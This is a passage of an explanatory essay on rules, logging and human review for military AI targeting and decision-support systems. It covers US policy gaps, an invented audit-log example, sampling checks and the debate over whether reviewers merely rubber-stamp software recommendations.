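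The directive covers weapon systems. Software that cues targets as part of a missile battery can fall under it, but a separate planning system such as Maven mostly does not, even if its recommendations determine what the weapons hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a proposal to close this gap. The House draft of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The draft names planning, target development, matching weapons to targets, and engagement recommendations, so it would cover every tool in the DASH trials.

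The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed, explicitly covers decision support. Governments that endorse it commit to testing their systems for defined uses, keeping methods and data open to audit by their own defence staff, and training users to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body checks compliance.

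The United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, have gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty. A treaty limited to such weapons would not cover a system that recommends 1,000 targets for people to approve.

| Rule | Binding | Covers advisory systems |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the US military | Only as part of a weapon system |
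| House draft | Not unless enacted | Yes |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes |
| UN talks | No treaty yet | Mostly not |
| Law of armed conflict | Yes | Through the people who use them |

The law of armed conflict applies to advisory systems indirectly. People who plan an attack must take feasible precautions to verify that the target is a military one, whatever software they use. Whether accepting a recommendation after a few seconds satisfies this duty depends on what else was feasible. An inquiry can judge that only if it knows what the person saw and how much time they had.

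### Separate logs

Investigators of a wrong strike need to know the machine's assessment, each person's assessment, and who had seen which assessments at the time. A single record per target might contain only "barracks, approved 09:31". Separate, time-stamped logs could supply the missing details, as the following invented example shows.

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Machine | Site 212 is a barracks, 90% confidence, from images two years old |
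| 09:00:05 | Display | Analyst's screen shows "barracks, 90%" |
| 09:00:25 | Analyst | Site 212 is a barracks; no images opened |
| 09:20:00 | Machine | New image, possible clinic; confidence in "barracks" falls to 60%; no alert, because the threshold is 50% |
| 09:31:00 | Display | Commander's screen shows "barracks, confirmed by analyst" |
| 09:31:10 | Commander | Strike approved |

If the inquiry had only the single record, it would probably blame the commander or the analyst. The separate logs show that the analyst entered the same answer 20 seconds after seeing the machine's and opened no images, so the "confirmation" added almost nothing. They also show that the machine had evidence of a clinic 11 minutes before the commander approved the strike, and that neither the analyst nor the commander saw it. Whoever set the alert threshold at 50% and whoever chose the words "confirmed by analyst"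 therefore share responsibility.

Designers are most likely to leave out the display log, but without it someone could mistake the analyst's entry for an independent judgment. The logs should also include the software version, the level of automation, and the recommendations that people rejected. If the archive held only approved targets, no one could calculate how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

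In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes after-action reports on where AI advice worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. These boards would need logs that neither the unit nor the software company could alter. One way to provide such logs is to copy each entry immediately to an archive that another organisation controls.

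Investigating only known failures would miss mistakes that nobody reported. A second team could recheck a random sample of approved targets without seeing the first team's conclusions. But a small sample gives little reassurance. If the team rechecks 50 of 1,000 targets and finds no errors, nearly 6% of the targets could still be wrong. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% are wrong, the team would have to recheck about 300 and find no errors.

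Even complete logs leave out conversations unless the system also stores audio. Staff who know that investigators will count opened images may also open every image without looking at any. An inquiry could detect some of this from the timing, for example if someone opened six images in four seconds, which is too fast to study them.

### Whether review can keep up

Keating argues that a human in the loop does not remove the dangers of AI-enabled warfare. He cites the planned boarding of the Chinese ship and a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If that report is right, human approval prevented few of the system's errors.

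Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, attributes part of the problem to intelligence officers who don't question their sources or pass on their doubts. Such officers have always existed, but she thinks AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of where their information came from. Requiring human approval won't correct this, because the person giving the approval is the source of the problem.

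Supporters of human review reply that people and software have different strengths. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who works on the trials, said in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026) that human-machine teams will outperform either people or machines working alone, though she acknowledged that the tools are not perfect. Claude thinks programmers given more than two weeks can include the factors the early tools missed, and he still expects a person to make the decision. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, which is modest evidence that military training helps, though they had several seconds to look at each aircraft themselves.

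The disagreement depends partly on whether the person has any evidence apart from the machine's. Keating mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Petrov had his own view of how a real attack would look. A reviewer whose only information is the software's ranked list has nothing comparable, and more time would help little.

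Oversight also depends on whether commanders are willing to slow down. They are responsible for what their units do and can limit how many recommendations each reviewer receives. Rechecking 1,000 targets for 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, which 32 people could do in an eight-hour shift. That is a small staff for a war, so the number of targets alone does not make review impossible. The check would have to include something recent, such as a new image, because spending 15 minutes on the same old file would reproduce the same mistake.

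Delay does more harm in some tasks than in others. A Patriot crew cannot postpone a decision about an incoming missile, but a building will usually still be there the next day. The case against fast review is therefore strongest for fixed targets, where the military usually has time to wait for the check.
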